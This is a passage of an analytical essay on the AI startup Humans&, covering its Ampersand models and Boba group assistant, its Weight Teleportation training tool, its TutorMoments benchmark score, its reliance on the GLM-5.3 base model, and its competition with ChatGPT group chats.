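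Taylor Sorensen, also on eWeek's list of early staff, had written about this before the company existed. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen, Mireshghallah and others, distinguishes three ways for a model to handle disagreement. It can present the range of reasonable answers, which for the dinner would mean laying out all three options with their drawbacks. It can adapt to the values of a particular person or group, which would mean asking the friends which rule they want and applying it. Or it can give answers in the same proportions as some population would, which would mean suggesting the steakhouse two times in three. This third approach is more suitable for simulating a survey than for choosing a restaurant.

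The argument is right about the final choice, but not about the whole task. A program can check whether the pizzeria is open on Sunday, whether it serves anything Emma can eat and whether all six people are free. Other labs already train models on open-ended tasks, using written criteria and AI judges, so Humans& is proposing a different reward for such tasks.

### Ampersand, Boba and Ampersand Tutor

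Humans& released its first products in autumn 2026, after Andi Peng had left: a model called Ampersand, an assistant called Boba that works in individual and group chats, and Ampersand Tutor, a model for teaching. Boba is closest to the January plan, since all six friends could use it in one conversation.

The company also published some of its training software. A news item from 2 November, reposted on *Humans And*, the company's profile on the jobs site Simplify, describes the tool, called Weight Teleportation. Reinforcement learning on large models usually uses two sets of graphics cards. One set, the samplers, generates attempts with the current model, and the other updates the model using the scores for those attempts. After each update, the new weights, the numbers that make up the model, must be sent to the samplers. For GLM-5.3, a very large Chinese model, the weights take up 445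 gigabytes even in a compact format. Sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about six minutes.

Weight Teleportation sends only the weights that have changed. Most updates are probably too small to alter a weight after it is rounded to the compact format, so the compressed changes came to 2.65 gigabytes, or 0.6 percent of the model. The same connection could carry that in about two seconds. The samplers pause for 0.22 seconds, and the whole process takes less than four seconds. With faster updates, fewer attempts come from an outdated version of the model, a problem Eric Zelikman would have known from training agents at xAI.

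This is decent evidence that Humans& was doing large-scale reinforcement learning, as it had said it would. It isn't evidence about collaboration, because the open-source software would be just as useful to a lab that trains agents to do office work unattended.

### What Ampersand Tutor's score means

Ampersand Tutor reportedly scored 0.754 on the TutorMoments benchmark, compared with 0.500 for GLM-5.3, the model it started from. Ai2 introduced the benchmark in August 2026 to measure whether a model helps a student at the right moments and otherwise holds back. According to Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of one-on-one lessons from an American tutoring program. They marked the moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier to start and pushing the student to do more of the reasoning. The benchmark gives a model the transcript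 up to one of those moments and tests what it does next.

Suppose a student stops while adding 3/4 and 1/8. If the student has never seen unlike denominators, the tutor might suggest turning 3/4 into eighths. If the student did three similar problems a minute ago, asking what worked last time may be better. *TutorMoments*, the paper on the benchmark of the same name, objects that earlier tests rewarded behavior such as withholding the answer whether or not it suited the moment. If half the moments in a test called for simplifying the problem and half did not, a tutor that always or never simplified would be right half the time. If the scores are read as shares of moments handled well, GLM-5.3 did no better than a tutor with one fixed habit, and Ampersand Tutor handled about half of the remaining moments correctly.

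That is a real improvement, and it suits the company's stated purpose, because a tutor that leaves the reasoning to the student directly empowers people. But the comparison was easy to win, because Humans& trained its model to teach, while Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, had concentrated on other things. A harder comparison would be with the strongest general models, or with GLM-5.3 carefully instructed on when to hold back. The benchmark had also been public since August, so a developer could have trained with it in mind.

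Another limit of the test is that the student in the transcript never sees the model's reply, which is awkward for a company that criticizes single-turn training. The score can therefore reflect a teacher's view of a good next step, but not whether the student learned anything, then or a month later.

Humans& didn't make the benchmark, which makes the score more credible, but the two groups have ties. Shah had worked at Ai2, where he and Kyle Lo, one of the benchmark's researchers, both contributed to Olmo. Jacob Andreas of MIT, another of the benchmark's researchers, supervised Ross's doctoral research. Such ties are normal in a small field and no reason to suspect the score, but a result from a school district with no ties to either group would be stronger evidence.

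### Building on a Chinese model

TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as an update focused on coding, long-horizon tasks and cybersecurity. Z.ai, the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu, publishes the model's weights, so other companies can download the model and train it further.

"From the ground up" is not literally true of Ampersand Tutor, because Z.ai chose the pretraining data, ran the pretraining and did a good deal of post-training before Humans& began. The phrase came from an investor, who may have meant only that collaboration would be a goal of training from the start, in which case it could still be accurate. But most readers in January would have understood it to mean a new model.

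The price of one pretraining run probably wasn't the obstacle. A common estimate of the number of calculations in pretraining is

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each word fragment and D is the number of fragments it trains on. GLM-5, the model that GLM-5.3 updates, uses about 40 billion parameters at a time and trained on 28.5 trillion fragments, which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations. A leading graphics card of the previous generation does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second and rents for around $2 an hour. At those rates the run would cost about $10 million, or 2 percent of the seed round. The estimate leaves out the failed experiments, the data and the salaries, which usually cost far more than the final run. It also leaves out time. A team of about 20 people that wanted to release something within a year had good reason to start from a model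 that already worked.

There is also a scientific case for doing so. Noah Goodman's research suggests that chatbots learn to answer too quickly during post-training. If so, a lab can fix the fault at that stage, as STaR-GATE partly did with a small finished model.

The choice still has drawbacks. GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August, so Humans& had at most a few months to train on it, and many of the abilities it inherited are the kind Peng had objected to at Anthropic. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, lists a license named after the model instead of a standard open-source one, so Humans& depends on terms that Z.ai wrote. Any competitor can also start from the same model, and a company that adapts someone else's model is not obviously a frontier AI lab, at least for that product.

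### Competition from larger labs

The main objection to the plan is that a larger lab can add group features to a stronger model. OpenAI had done so two months before Humans& announced its funding. In November 2025 it tested group chats in a few markets, including Japan and New Zealand, and then released them worldwide. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported that up to 20 people could join and listed planning trips and events among the uses, so the feature already served a group like our six friends. Axios also named a startup competitor, Continua, which had raised its first funding from GV, a firm that later invested in Humans&.

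OpenAI had thought about some of the same problems. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Introduces Group Chats While Perplexity Debuts Comet on Android* quotes its promise that ChatGPT would "know when to jump in and when to stay quiet", and adds that each user's memory stays private. That protects Farid's remark about money, but it also means that ChatGPT may not know about Emma's diet in the group, even if she has mentioned it in her own chats for a year. Humans& could plausibly improve on this with an assistant that uses private facts without revealing them.

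According to Roko's Basilisk, the company replies that a model trained with reinforcement learning for coordination is fundamentally different from a general model with memory and agent features added. That distinction is fair, because letting six people type into one window doesn't change what the model has learned to do, and a model that has learned to please Ana will keep pleasing her. But OpenAI or Google could also train for groups, and they could do it with stronger models. Ampersand Tutor weakens the reply a little further, because it too began as a general model. The reply is strongest as an argument about priorities, since a large lab earns much of its money from programmers and businesses that want finished work, and might not accept a model that is slightly worse at coding in exchange for one that is better at settling a disagreement.

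Distribution may be the harder problem. Axios reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* explains that a user can invite others by sharing a link. A group assistant is only useful if the whole group joins. If six friends decide independently and each is 90 percent likely to accept ChatGPT, there is a 53 percent chance that all six will. If each is 50 percent likely to try an unfamiliar app, the chance is under 2 percent. Friends do persuade one another, so the real gap is smaller, but a startup in this market needs more than a slightly better model. Roko's Basilisk asks whether businesses, too, will adopt a new platform or wait for the tools they already pay for, such as Slack, to gain the same abilities.

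### Whether the products help people work together

No public evidence yet shows that they do. The TutorMoments result concerns one student and one tutor, and the speed of Weight Teleportation concerns computers. The product Boba could provide evidence, but nobody has published a trial comparing groups that use it with groups that use ChatGPT or an ordinary messaging app.

Such a trial is possible even though most group decisions have no known right answer. Psychologists have long used tasks in which each member of a group receives a different set of facts about, say, three job candidates, and only the combined facts reveal the best one. Groups often choose badly because they spend their time on the facts everyone has. An assistant that drew out the other facts would raise the share of groups that choose well, and researchers could measure that improvement without asking anyone how they felt.

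The trial would have to be fairly large, because each group counts as one result. If 60 percent of groups chose correctly with an ordinary messaging app and 75 percent did so with Boba, researchers would need about 150 groups on each side, or some 1,800 people in groups of six, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Although that would be a big study for a university laboratory, it would be a small one for a company with $480 million and its own group chat product.
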